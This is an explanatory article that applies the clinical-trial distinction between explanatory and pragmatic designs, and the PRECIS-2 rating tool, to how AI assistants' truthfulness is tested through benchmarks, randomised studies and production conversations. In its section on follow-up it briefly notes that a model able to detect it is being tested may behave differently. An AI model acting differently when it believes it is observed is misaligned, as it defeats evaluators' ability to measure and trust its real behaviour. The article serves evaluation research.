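# Explanatory and pragmatic evaluation of AI assistants: from benchmark scores to truthfulness in use

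## Two kinds of clinical trial, and how AI assistants are tested

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. People use assistants to look up facts, draft letters and write software, and companies buy them for their staff or provide them to customers. Assistants sometimes make false statements in the same confident tone as correct ones, so buyers and users have good reason to ask how often a particular assistant will give them false information.

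The published figures that come closest to an answer are mostly benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method, and its score describes how a system did on those questions under the tester's settings. The user will ask other questions, word them differently, and may reach the system through a product with different settings. Any of these differences can change how often the system says something false.

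The framing of a question can greatly change how a model performs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experimenters presented the same statistical relationships once as an academic matter and once as part of a request for practical advice, then scored whether the models remained cautious about inferring causation from correlation. The models did so in 91.7% to 100% of cases in the academic framing, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% in the advice framing. A tester who used only one framing would therefore have reached a very different conclusion about the same models than a tester who used only the other. Which figure matters to a given user depends on what that user asks.

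Medical researchers have worked on a similar difficulty since the 1960s. A drug can do well in a trial but disappoint in ordinary care. They call a treatment's effect under ideal conditions its *efficacy*, and its effect under usual conditions its *effectiveness*. The cancer trial review *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism* (Saesen, Depreytere and colleagues, 2023) attributes the gap partly to how few trials copy ordinary care.

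### The radiotherapy example

In *Therapeutic trials in cancer*, a working paper for the World Health Organization, Schneiderman (1966) distinguished two kinds of cancer trial. Drug-oriented trials were meant to show whether a drug had enough promise for further testing, and how best to give it. Patient-oriented trials were meant to show a doctor how to treat the next patient. The French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch (1967) made a related but different distinction in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*. They argued that most trials went wrong at the start because their planners had not decided which of two problems they wanted to solve. An *explanatory* trial is meant to find out whether and how a treatment works under controlled conditions. A *pragmatic* trial is meant to help people choose between options under the conditions in which they will use them.

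Their example was an imaginary trial of a drug that may make tumours more sensitive to radiation. Patients take the drug for 30 days and then have radiotherapy. The comparison group has radiotherapy alone, and the planners must decide when to start it.

If they want to know whether the drug sensitises tumours, the comparison group should also wait 30 days, so that both groups begin radiotherapy on the same day and differ only in the drug. If they want to know how to treat patients, the comparison group should start radiotherapy at once, because a doctor who had decided against the drug would have no reason to make anyone wait. The groups then differ in both the drug and the delay, which is correct for the practical decision because a patient who chooses the drug also gets the delay.

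Some invented numbers show how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose that five-year survival is 50% with immediate radiotherapy, 40% with radiotherapy after an empty 30-day wait, and 47% with the drug followed by radiotherapy. The explanatory trial compares 47% with 40% and finds that the drug helps. The pragmatic trial compares 47% with 50% and finds that patients do better without it. Both findings are true, and a simple sum connects them:

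effect of choosing the drug (−3 points) = effect of the drug itself (+7) + effect of the delay (−10)

A trial with two arms measures only one difference. The explanatory trial gives the +7 and the pragmatic trial gives the −3, but neither measures the effect of the delay, which is needed to get from one result to the other. A larger trial would not help, because a pragmatic result of −3 is equally compatible with a drug that does nothing and a delay that lowers survival by three points. A trial with three arms (immediate radiotherapy, delayed radiotherapy, and the drug followed by radiotherapy) measures all three survival rates, which give the effect of the drug, the effect of the delay and their sum. It needs more patients, and it leaves one group of people with cancer untreated for a month, which may be hard to justify.

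A two-arm trial sometimes answers both the scientific and the practical question. If the explanatory trial shows that the drug does nothing, and waiting cannot do patients good, the doctor knows to start radiotherapy at once. If the pragmatic trial shows that patients on the drug do better despite the delay, something about the treatment must be helping, although it could be the drug's chemistry, the patients' belief in it, or both. Schwartz and Lellouch concluded that an explanatory trial always answers the scientific question but only sometimes the practical one, and that the reverse is true of a pragmatic trial.

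The problem also arises when patients' behaviour affects the result. Taking an antibiotic four times a day keeps its level in the body steadier than taking it twice a day, but patients forget more of the doses. If the twice-daily group also takes two dummy pills a day, both groups have four pills to take, and the trial isolates the effect of the steadier level. Without the dummy pills, the trial measures the combined effect of steadier levels and missed doses, as they would occur at home.

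### What follows from the aim

The aim investigators choose for a trial guides most of their other decisions. Two trials from 1986 illustrate this. Both tested an infusion of the same dose of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in people who had just had a heart attack.

The more explanatory trial, ISAM, enrolled about 1,700 patients at specialist hospitals. It excluded people over 75 and anyone who arrived more than six hours after the attack began, and it gave the comparison group a placebo infusion. Deaths within 21 days did not differ significantly between the groups. Much of the trial report was about a heart-muscle enzyme in the blood, which the investigators used to estimate how much muscle had died. The more pragmatic trial, GISSI, enrolled 11,806 patients in 176 coronary care units, over 90% of all such units in Italy. It accepted people up to 12 hours after the attack,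 left the rest of their care to the hospital and used no placebo. After 21 days, 10.7% of the streptokinase group had died, against 13% of the others. Much of the difference in how clear the results were comes from the difference in the trials' size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of design. But GISSI could be that large because its procedures were so simple.

The enzyme level in ISAM is a *surrogate outcome*, an easily obtained measure used in place of the result that matters. Surrogates suit an explanatory trial because they respond quickly and are closely related to the mechanism under study, but they are less useful for making a decision. Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015), in *The PRECIS-2 tool*, give the example of a programme to prevent falls among elderly people living at home. Bone density and muscle strength are convenient to measure, but the people concerned want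 to know whether they will fall, so a pragmatic trial would count falls.

Explanatory trials choose patients by the same logic, selecting people who should show an effect if there is one and who will take the treatment as instructed. Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009), in *Making trials matter*, describe a doctor trying to apply the results of HOPE, a large heart-disease trial, to a stroke patient. Unlike the doctor's own patients, HOPE's participants had been screened twice. A long list of exclusions ruled some people out, and a trial period before the main study then removed nearly one in ten of the rest because they did not take the drug reliably, had side effects or withdrew consent.

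Investigators must also decide how to count people who stop their assigned treatment partway through. An *intention-to-treat analysis* counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the treatment. Armitage (1998) sets out the case for this method in *Attitudes in clinical trials*. It preserves the balance that random assignment created, and it compares treatment strategies as they work in practice, including lapses. Comparing only the people who complied is suspect, because they differ from other patients in ways that affect their health. But he also notes that people may lapse more or less often in a trial than in ordinary care, and that lapses dilute any effect the treatment has on those who take it.

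Armitage describes a simple way to recover that undiluted effect. Again with invented numbers, suppose 80% of the drug group take the drug and 60% of these recover, while 30% of the non-takers recover. Recovery in the whole drug group is then 54%. If 46% of the control group recover, intention to treat gives a benefit of 8 points. Comparing the takers' 60% with the whole control group would give 14 points, which is too high, since takers may be healthier to begin with. Now assume that the non-takers would have done equally well in either group. A fifth of the control group would then also be non-takers with 30% recovery, so the other four-fifths must have recovered at a rate of 50% to produce the overall 46%. The benefit to people who take the drug is 60 minus 50, or 10 points, which equals the intention-to-treat benefit divided by the share who comply (8 ÷ 0.8). The 10 points estimate efficacy,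 and the 8 points are the effect of offering the drug to patients like these. Armitage warns that the assumption is safer for survival than for symptoms, because being in one group or the other may itself change what patients report.

The aim of a trial also affects its statistics. Schwartz and Lellouch reasoned that if two treatments are equally good, a doctor who picks either has made no mistake, so a pragmatic trial need only guard against recommending the worse treatment when the difference is large enough to matter. A trial designed this way needs less than half the usual number of patients. The idea never caught on, and Armitage finds it too simple because doctors seldom change what they do on the strength of a single trial, especially when the difference is not significant.

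Pragmatic trials also have drawbacks. Varied patients and loose procedures dilute effects, as *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* points out, so the trials must be large to detect them. Even then the result is an average, which does not show what the treatment will do for an 80-year-old man with high blood pressure and failing kidneys.

### The nine domains of PRECIS-2

Schwartz and Lellouch thought that trialists had mostly taken the explanatory approach without noticing that they had a choice. Schwartz, Flamant and Lellouch (1970) later wrote in *L'essai thérapeutique chez l'homme* that, after some twenty years of rigorous trials, doctors and statisticians found that the conclusions were too often "true" but unusable. Incentives also favoured the explanatory approach. From 1962 American law required drug makers to demonstrate efficacy, and the regulator's guidance treated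 poor compliance and poorly trained observers as carelessness that hides differences between treatments, although both are common in ordinary care. Companies wanted to show a costly new drug at its best.

PRECIS-2 is a tool for catching this mismatch while a trial is being designed. The planners first state whether they want to know if the treatment *can* work under ideal conditions or *does* work under usual ones. They then rate nine features of the design from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic) and check whether the ratings fit the stated aim. Loudon and colleagues developed it from an earlier version that users had criticised for uncertain agreement between raters, among other things. The table summarises the PRECIS-2 guidance's examples for each end of the scale.

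| Domain | Explanatory end (score 1) | Pragmatic end (score 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Many exclusions, such as people who comply poorly or are unlikely to respond; selection tests not used in usual care | The same people who would get the treatment in usual care |
| Recruitment | Invitation letters, advertising, payments | Through ordinary appointments |
| Setting | A single centre, or only specialised or academic centres | The same settings as usual care |
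| Organisation | Extra staff, training and resources | The staff and resources already there |
| Flexibility (delivery) | Strict protocol, with monitoring of those who give the treatment | Practitioners decide on details as they normally would |
| Flexibility (adherence) | Exclusion of people who comply poorly; measures to improve compliance | No more than the usual encouragement |
| Follow-up | More frequent and longer visits, extensive data collection | No more than usual follow-up |
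| Primary outcome | A surrogate, or an assessment that needs expertise not found in usual care | A result of obvious importance to the participants |
| Primary analysis | Only people who completed or followed the treatment | Intention to treat, with all available data |

A trial's scores can vary a good deal between domains. Loudon and colleagues gave an asthma trial in rural South Africa a 5 for eligibility because it accepted anyone aged 15 or over whom a clinician suspected of having asthma, without a laboratory test. They gave a trial of treatments for facial palsy a 1 for its primary outcome because three experts graded photographs of the patients' faces, although in usual care the family doctor would judge the recovery.

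The scale measures how well a trial matches the place where people will use its results, not how realistic it is in general. A trial run only in the country's most specialised intensive care units has a pragmatic setting if its results are meant for those units, but an explanatory one if they are meant for all intensive care units. A high score does not mean that a trial is of high quality, and the tool does not assess whether its result is biased.

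### How testers measure truthfulness

The core of an AI assistant is a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. The company that offers the assistant adds standing instructions that the user does not see, an app or website, and often tools such as web search. Testers frequently skip these additions and send their questions straight to the model. They are trying to measure *truthfulness*, the degree to which an assistant makes correct statements and indicates when it is uncertain.

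AA-Omniscience, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is an example of such a test. The first version had 6,000 questions in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, a language model wrote the questions automatically from authoritative academic and industry sources, which keeps them unambiguous and makes it possible to produce thousands. Each model under test answers every question.

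The *grader* is the person or model that judges whether an answer is correct. Large tests usually use another language model, since marking so many answers by hand would be slow and expensive. Suppose the question is which article of a treaty sets the notice period, and the reference answer is Article 12. The grader marks "Article 12" as correct and "Article 14" as incorrect. It marks "I don't know", which is an *abstention*, as not attempted. Partial answers have their own category.

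Testers can turn these counts into several different figures. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the revised test of October 2026, reports three. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The net score rewards correct answers, penalises incorrect ones and ignores abstentions, on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

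The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered falsely out of those it did not get right. It is easily mistaken for the share of the model's answers that are false. In the first round of results in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high setting) both had an accuracy of 39%, so each failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively. Grok 4 therefore gave false answers to 39% of all questions, and GPT-5 to 49%.

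The hallucination rate can fall sharply while a model's knowledge barely changes. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had dropped from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of the improvement came from the model giving fewer wrong answers when it did not know the right one.

The figures can also rank the same models differently. In the October 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, as its scale suggests, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out at roughly 59% correct and 5% incorrect. Someone who checks every answer may prefer Fable 5.1 because it gives more correct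 answers, but someone who cannot check would do better with Gemini 4 Carbon because it gives fewer incorrect ones.

All of these figures still measure performance only on the benchmark's own questions. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, which is good evidence that another set of questions made in the same way would give nearly the same ranking. The correlation does not show whether a nurse or a tax adviser would see that ranking in their own work.

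Other kinds of study come closer to testing AI assistants in use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks, which score a model's outputs, from trials that randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and measure the effect on those people. Such a trial can show whether users end up believing something false, which scores on outputs alone cannot. But random assignment does not make a trial pragmatic. The guidelines warn of short artificial tasks, unrepresentative participants and systems that change soon after the study, and they advise treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration.

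The most direct record of use is *production traffic*, the real conversations that users have with a released assistant. It contains the questions people actually ask, in their own words, along with the follow-up questions and misunderstandings that a fixed test leaves out. Unlike benchmark questions, these conversations come without reference answers, so a grader who reads one about a rash or a lease has to find out the correct answer, sometimes without facts that only the user has. The conversations are also private, and a new assistant has none until people have begun to rely on it.

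## Model evaluations described as trial designs

PRECIS-2 users compare each feature of a trial with usual care, so anyone who applies the tool to a test of an AI assistant must first decide what counts as usual use. Nicholls, Zwarenstein and colleagues argue in *The importance of decision intent within descriptions of pragmatic trials* that trialists should begin by stating the decision their results will inform, because a design that suits one decision may not suit another. For example, a member of the public deciding whether to rely on an assistant's consumer app for factual questions would rate the same tests differently from a hospital choosing software to summarise patient records.

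Norton, Loudon and colleagues (2021) adapted the tool for trials that target health professionals rather than patients in *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent*. People who test language models in medicine also know most of the underlying questions. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists the research question, the reference standard and the size of the study among the matters that evaluators return to.

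### Translating the nine domains

In a trial, a patient receives a treatment and the investigators observe the outcome. In a benchmark, the assistant is the treatment, but no person receives it. The questions are the closest equivalent to patients, since the tester selects them, puts each one to the assistant and averages the results. In production traffic, the participants are real users who bring their own questions.

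*Eligibility* is the choice of which questions to include. A short-answer test admits only questions with one undisputed answer, much as an explanatory trial admits only patients with a confirmed diagnosis. This excludes most questions about whether to see a doctor or sign a lease. *Recruitment* is how the tester collects the questions. A tester who paid people to submit questions from their own lives would have fairly pragmatic eligibility but explanatory recruitment. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks that found several widespread problems, including weak sampling, vague definitions and missing reliability checks.

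*Setting* means whether the test uses the bare model or the product. Testers usually reach the bare model through an API, an interface for software developers, while the public uses an app or website. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares the two routes across several platforms, models and kinds of benchmark, and finds that API scores are not a reliable guide to scores in the app or website.

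*Organisation* covers the tools and expertise that the tester supplies, such as web search or a specialist who checks the answers. Extra resources lower a trial's rating, and for an assistant the rating should also fall when the tester removes something that users have. Loudon and colleagues make an exception for extra resources that are essential to the treatment. Planners should describe these as part of the treatment and leave them out of the rating. For example, if a law firm buys an assistant together with a lawyer's time to check every answer, the lawyer's checking is part of the treatment and does not lower the rating.

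*Delivery* is whether prompts are fixed or in users' own words, and *adherence* is whether users must follow the answer. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) describes a medical benchmark that rested on the assumption that users would give the model all the relevant information in one clean prompt, then follow its instructions perfectly. An experiment would rate 1 for adherence if people had to act on whatever the assistant told them, and 5 if they were free to check the answer elsewhere or ignore it.

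*Follow-up* is how closely the tester observes behaviour. Extra visits make a trial more explanatory partly because patients who receive more attention may behave differently. Users who know a researcher is reading the conversation may also behave differently, as may a model that can detect that it is being tested.

The *primary outcome* might be whether a reply matches a reference answer, or whether a person ends up believing something false. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, show how easily a trial can measure a convenient outcome and miss the important one. A randomised trial might find that AI-written summaries save doctors time on paperwork without showing that the summaries are faithful. A summary that changed "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy" would save just as much time. Finally, the *primary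 analysis* determines which replies count, including whether to count refusals and replies that the graders could not check.

### Two designs, rated

The first design is a closed-book short-answer test, in which the model must answer without web search or documents. Writers compose several thousand questions. The tester sends each one to the bare model with the same instruction, and a grader compares the replies with reference answers. The main result is the share of all questions that the model answered falsely.

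In the second design, the company that runs the assistant draws a random sample of last month's conversations from its app, leaving out those of users who have refused permission. Graders with access to reference works look for false statements in the replies. They set aside the replies they cannot check, and the main result is the share of the remaining replies that contain a false statement.

The ratings below are illustrative. Both designs are invented, and another rater could defend different numbers.

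| Domain | Closed-book test | Production sample |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 1: only questions with one short, undisputed answer | 4: nearly everything that users ask, apart from those who refused permission |
| Recruitment | 1: writers compose the questions for the test | 5: users ask for their own reasons, and the sampling comes afterwards |
| Setting | 1: the bare model | 5: the released app |
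| Organisation | 2: no web search, although the app would answer some such questions without it | 5: the app's normal tools |
| Flexibility (delivery) | 1: one fixed instruction, one question, one reply | 5: users' own words and follow-up questions |
| Flexibility (adherence) | 1, or blank: no user receives the answer | 5: users may check, ignore or act on the answer |
| Follow-up | 1: a grader inspects every reply, in an artificial session that ends there | 4: no extra contact with users, but the record stops when the conversation does |
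| Primary outcome | 2: a match with a reference answer | 3: a false statement to a real user, in a grader's judgement, whether or not it misled the user |
| Primary analysis | 5: every question counts, including those the model declined | 3: only the replies that graders could check |

The adherence rating for the closed-book test is debatable. Loudon and colleagues advise leaving the domain blank for treatments such as surgery, where patients cannot fail to comply once they have consented, and a test without users is similar. A rating of 1 makes sense if someone uses the score to predict harm, because that means assuming a user would accept every answer.

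The production sample gets its lowest ratings for outcome and analysis because its questions have no reference answers. The closed-book test rates higher for analysis because its writers restricted eligibility to questions that a grader could settle, which made a complete analysis possible.

Averaging the nine ratings would give about 1.7 for the test and 4.3 for the production sample, but would hide this pattern. Nicholls and colleagues object to such averages in general, because researchers who classify published trials by their average rating have used different cut-offs without a clear rationale, and because nobody has established how much weight each domain deserves.

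### How well raters agree

Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues (2017), in *The PRECIS-2 tool has good interrater reliability and reasonable discriminant validity*, asked 19 experienced trialists to rate 15 trial protocols, although 12 of the trialists rated only ten. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when all the variation in ratings comes from differences between the trials and near 0 when it comes from disagreement between raters. In their main analysis, of ten trials and 12 raters, the coefficient exceeded 0.65 in seven of the nine domains and was highest for eligibility, at 0.89. It was 0.60 for recruitment and 0.57 for adherence, both with very wide margins of error, and raters complained that the protocols gave too little information about these two domains. The raters had not designed the trials and did not discuss them with one another,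 so the tool may work better for a team planning its own trial.

The investigators also checked *discriminant validity*, here whether the ratings could separate pragmatic from explanatory trials. Two of them first sorted the 15 trials into "more pragmatic" and "more explanatory", agreeing on 12 before discussion. For each domain, they then calculated a value that is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The values ranged from 0.57 for organisation to 0.75 for primary outcome. With so few trials, all nine confidence intervals included 0.5, so the ratings in any single domain may have separated the trials no better than guessing.

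A newer study, *Retrospective use of the Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary-2 trial design tool* (Willis, Shiely and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. Two pairs of reviewers rated 30 published trials. Agreement within pairs, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was no higher than 0.33 in any domain. Agreement was no better between the joint ratings that each pair settled on. But in eight domains the reviewers' ratings were within one point of each other more than 70% of the time.

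Much of the contrast between the two studies comes from the choice of statistic. In *Integrating pragmatic and implementation science randomized clinical trial approaches*, seven raters assessed two trials, with intraclass correlations of 0.77 to 0.87 but kappas of only 0.25 to 0.37. Basic kappa counts ratings of 4 and 5 as complete disagreement, while an intraclass correlation penalises the difference only slightly.

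The 2017 coefficients also appear to describe the average rating of a whole panel, which is steadier than any one person's. One of the reported confidence intervals, for seven raters, reaches down to −0.54, and a coefficient for single raters could not go below about −0.2 with a panel of that size. A standard formula converts a panel's coefficient *R*, for *k* raters, into the coefficient for one rater:

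single-rater reliability = *R* ÷ (*k* − (*k* − 1) × *R*)

Reliability falls from 0.89 for the average of 12 raters to 0.40 for a single rater on eligibility, and from 0.57 to 0.10 on adherence. On this reading, the two studies broadly agree that a panel's average is fairly dependable and one person's rating is not. The table above contains only one set of ratings, so the one-point difference in primary outcome means little. The four-point differences in recruitment, setting and delivery are much less likely to depend on who does the rating.

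### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

Loudon and colleagues designed the nine domains for a trial with two arms, one of them usual care, but a benchmark often has no comparison group. This hardly matters to someone choosing between two assistants, because each assistant serves as the comparison for the other. Both can answer the same questions, so random assignment is unnecessary. The lack of a comparison group is a serious problem for someone choosing between an assistant and a search engine or a pharmacist. If 5% of the assistant's replies contain a false statement, that could be better or worse than the search engine or pharmacist would do.

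The lack of a comparison group makes realistic design more important. If unusually hard questions add ten percentage points to every assistant's error rate, the difference between two assistants stays the same, but each assistant's own rate is ten points too high. Medical researchers have also found that PRECIS-2 has limited coverage of comparison groups. *Comments, suggestions, and criticisms of the Pragmatic Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary-2* (2024) collected 89 articles with substantive comments on the tool, to prepare for a third version. The suggestions included new domains for the comparison arm and for blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. *How Pragmatic Are Sarcopenia Intervention Studies?*, a review of 54 trials of treatments for age-related muscle loss, added a tenth domain for the control group.

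A second difference is that models change after testing. A drug's formula normally stays the same after a trial, but a company can replace the model behind an app overnight. The domains still translate to model evaluations, but any result goes out of date sooner. This affects pragmatic evaluations more, because testers can run a benchmark on the day of release but can't collect a production sample until people have used the new version.

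A more serious problem for the analogy is that a model may have been trained on the test. If a benchmark's questions and answers are in its training data, the model may reproduce them without being able to answer similar questions. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) calls this perhaps the most fundamental limitation of benchmarks. Drug trials have no real equivalent, since a drug cannot learn about the trial's patients in advance. PRECIS-2 would not reveal the problem, because it does not assess bias. A test made entirely of real users' questions could have high ratings for eligibility and recruitment and still give a worthless score if the model had seen the answers. Evaluators therefore need a separate check for such leaks. New conversations are safer, because they take place after the model's training.

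AI testers, however, can repeat a test easily and at low cost. In the radiotherapy example, separating the effect of the drug from the effect of the delay required a third group of patients. A tester can put the same question to the same model with and without web search, then in a user's wording and in an examiner's, using a new conversation each time. Five features with two settings each give 32 combinations, and a tester could run all of them on the same questions to measure how much each design choice changes the result. Clinical researchers can seldom do this. The method works only for features the tester controls, and recruiting another thousand people to use the answers is still expensive.

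The word "ideal" can also mislead. Explanatory trials usually give a treatment its best chance, so doctors expect its effect to shrink in ordinary care. A closed-book test isolates factual recall, but its conditions may be harsher than normal use because the model cannot look anything up and the questions may be unusually difficult. The model's error rate on the test could be higher or lower than in the app, and readers cannot tell which from the label "explanatory".

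Finally, the population is harder to define for an assistant than for a clinical trial. A stroke trial can describe the patients to whom its results should apply. Mukundan and colleagues point out that in open-ended conversation, what users type next depends partly on the assistant's earlier replies and on the design of the product. Past conversations alone therefore cannot establish what future ones will be like, and an average score does not guarantee performance in future use without further assumptions. This problem affects a sample of last month's production conversations as well as a benchmark, though the sample starts much closer to the target population. The problem is smaller for a narrow tool, such as one that only extracts dates from invoices.

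### The "no continuum" objection

Janiaud and Hemkens (2024), in *Modern trials are most useful when they are pragmatic and explanatory*, reject the single scale that underlies PRECIS-2 because it implies that a trial can become more pragmatic only by becoming less explanatory. They accept that it used to be hard to study how a treatment works without disturbing ordinary care. But researchers can now do this with little or no interference by using routine health records, running parts of a trial remotely and using digital biomarkers, which are measurements from devices such as phones and watches. They conclude that "pragmatic" and "explanatory" are separate dimensions, and that the most useful trials combine them. They also distinguish between invasive and noninvasive explanatory features.

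AI companies are well placed to collect noninvasive evidence. An app can record which web pages the assistant retrieved before it replied. If the reply contains a false statement, a grader can see whether the page was wrong or the assistant misreported it. Users don't notice the recording, so evaluators can explain the error without making the evaluation less realistic.

The argument is weaker when answering the explanatory question requires changing the treatment itself. In the radiotherapy trial, the comparison group either starts at once or waits 30 days, and one group cannot do both, however much data is recorded. To find out how much web search reduces errors among real users, a company might have to switch it off for some of them, who would then no longer have the normal product. A single study can answer both questions by adding another group, but each group still receives only one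 version.

The developers of PRECIS-2 are closer to this position than the word "continuum" suggests. *PRECIS-2 in systematic reviews* (Zwarenstein, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) treats the intention behind a trial as one of two kinds and places only the individual features on a scale. It gives the trial as a whole no score, so a single trial can mix the two. Janiaud and Hemkens still have a point about the individual scales, because under the PRECIS-2 guidance, collecting more data about the treatment than usual can lower the follow-up rating even if the people concerned never notice.

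There is also a philosophical objection that a trial can resemble ordinary practice without showing what works in practice. Some realistic features make this harder to find out. If patients know which treatment they are having, as they would in ordinary care, their expectations can affect the symptoms they report. An assistant's thumbs-up button has a similar problem. It is realistic in that it is part of the product, real users press it for their own reasons, and collecting the data requires no extra contact, but a user who believes a false answer may well approve of it. A result from one country's clinics or one company's app, however realistic, also supports a prediction about another only if there are reasons to think the relevant conditions are alike.

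The tool's developers answered earlier critics by narrowing its purpose. In *PRECIS-2 helps researchers design more applicable RCTs*, Zwarenstein, Treweek and Loudon (2017) say it is for people designing trials, and refer those deciding whether to apply a result to a separate reporting guideline. Nicholls and colleagues go further and accept that a design with a low rating can be the right choice. They give the example of a trial that compares vaccination schedules by measuring antibodies in the blood. Under the guidance, that outcome would be rated very explanatory, but it suits the decision because health authorities rely on antibody levels when they set vaccination policy. Using expert graders similarly lowers the outcome rating of a production sample, because ordinary users have no such experts, but the graders are still a better source on whether a reply was true than the users who believed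 it.

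## Which questions are asked

A benchmark score is an average over questions, so it depends on both how well the model answers each kind of question and how many of each kind the test contains. The proportions of different kinds of question, in a test or in real use, are called the *case mix*, a term hospital statisticians use for the mix of patients a hospital admits. A hospital that admits sicker people can have a higher death rate than its neighbour and still give better care.

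### Expected error

Anyone who knows how often a model errs on each type of question can work out its error rate for any case mix:

expected error = sum over all question types of (share of questions in use × error rate on that type)

Take an invented example with two types of question, everyday and obscure. Model A errs on 1% of everyday questions and 40% of obscure ones. Model B errs on 3% and 20%. On a test made up entirely of obscure questions, B wins easily, with half of A's error rate. But suppose that only 5% of the questions in use are obscure:

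A: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

B: 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.85%

Now A is the better choice. The two models have equal error rates when the obscure share *s* satisfies 1 + 39*s* = 3 + 17*s*, which gives 2/22, or about 9%. A makes fewer errors only below that share. The test correctly measured performance on obscure questions, but most users ask other kinds of questions.

The mix of question types does not always matter. If a model errs equally often on every type, its score is the same for any mix. A model that does better than another on every type also scores higher for any mix, so changing the mix can reverse a ranking only if each model does better on at least one type.

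Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, replace the two types with a continuous scale of difficulty from 0 to 1. They prove that a benchmark can misstate the gap between two models by at most a distance multiplied by a slope. The distance is how far, on average, the benchmark's questions would have to move along the scale to match the mix of questions in use. The slope is the most that the gap between the models changes per unit of difficulty. If the real gap is larger than this limit, the benchmark ranks the models correctly.

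In the example above, suppose everyday questions are at 0 on the scale and obscure ones at 1. To match real use, 95% of the test's questions would have to move the whole length of the scale, so the distance is 0.95. A leads by 2 points on everyday questions and B leads by 20 on obscure ones, so the gap changes by 22 points. The limit on the test's error is 0.95 × 22 = 20.9 points. This is far more than the real gap of 0.9, so the theorem does not rule out a flip. The test is wrong by the full 20.9 points, since it puts B ahead by 20 when B is really behind by 0.9.

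Sun and colleagues also measured how evenly 25 popular benchmarks spread their questions across levels of difficulty. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of models of widely varying ability. Ten of the 25 were at a distance of 0.10 or more from a perfectly even spread, including MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, at 0.157. An even spread is a sensible default when a tester doesn't know where the models differ, but it doesn't describe real use. Each scale also runs only from the benchmark's own easiest question to its hardest. AIME26, a set of competition mathematics problems, comes closer to an even spread than MedQA does, although few people bring such problems to an assistant.

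### How testers choose questions

Experts, and increasingly language models, write many test questions from scratch. They favour questions that a grader can settle, but even among these, the choice of subject can greatly change the result. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with an earlier model, o3. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share answered wrongly without web access fell from 46% to 40%, a reduction of 13%. On requests for biographies and for detailed accounts of a topic, factual errors fell by more than 80%, with or without web access. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, the share of factual claims containing an error fell by 65% with web access.

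The tests differed both in their questions and in the number of claims per answer, since a biography contains many and a SimpleQA answer only one. But web access cannot explain why the improvement was so much larger on biographies than on SimpleQA. Someone who saw only the SimpleQA result would have thought GPT-5 was barely more truthful than o3.

Exams are a convenient source of benchmark questions because they come with official answers. But examiners give candidates all the facts they need and have little reason to include questions that everyone gets right. Users often leave out important facts and ask many easy questions.

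Questions taken from real work can still be an unrepresentative mix. SWE-bench tests whether a model can resolve real problem reports from software projects on GitHub. *Trace2Eval* (2026) compares 1,531 tasks from several SWE-bench sets with records of how people use coding assistants. About 72% of the tasks would have to move to a different broad category to match the observed mix. For a set of tasks chosen to match the records, the figure was about 1%.

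Testers also collect questions that earlier models got wrong. This keeps a test difficult as models improve, but it is unfair to the earlier models. Suppose an old model errs on 5% of questions in use, and a test consists of exactly those questions. The old model fails all of them by construction, so a new model that fails only 40% looks much better. But the new model may also err on 3% of the questions that the old one got right, which the test leaves out. Its error rate in use would then be 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 3% = 4.85%, almost the same as the old model's 5%.

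### What six health benchmarks contain

*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple, 2026) gives the most detailed count of what a group of benchmarks contains. The researchers gathered 20,034 health questions from six public benchmarks and removed 1,327 that seemed to come from health professionals. GPT-5.2 then labelled most of the remaining 18,707 on 16 features, such as the user's aim, age group and language, and how serious the situation was. A simple rule-based program labelled the questions in two sets built on Fitbit data.

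To check the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 independently label the questions in one benchmark, HealthBench. It agreed with GPT-5.2 on 90% of labels on average. Two physicians then judged the labels for aim, topic and risk on 80 questions, half of them picked because the two models disagreed, and found 97% of GPT-5.2's labels reasonable. That is a looser standard than correct, since two different labels can both be reasonable, but it is good enough for differences as large as the ones the study found.

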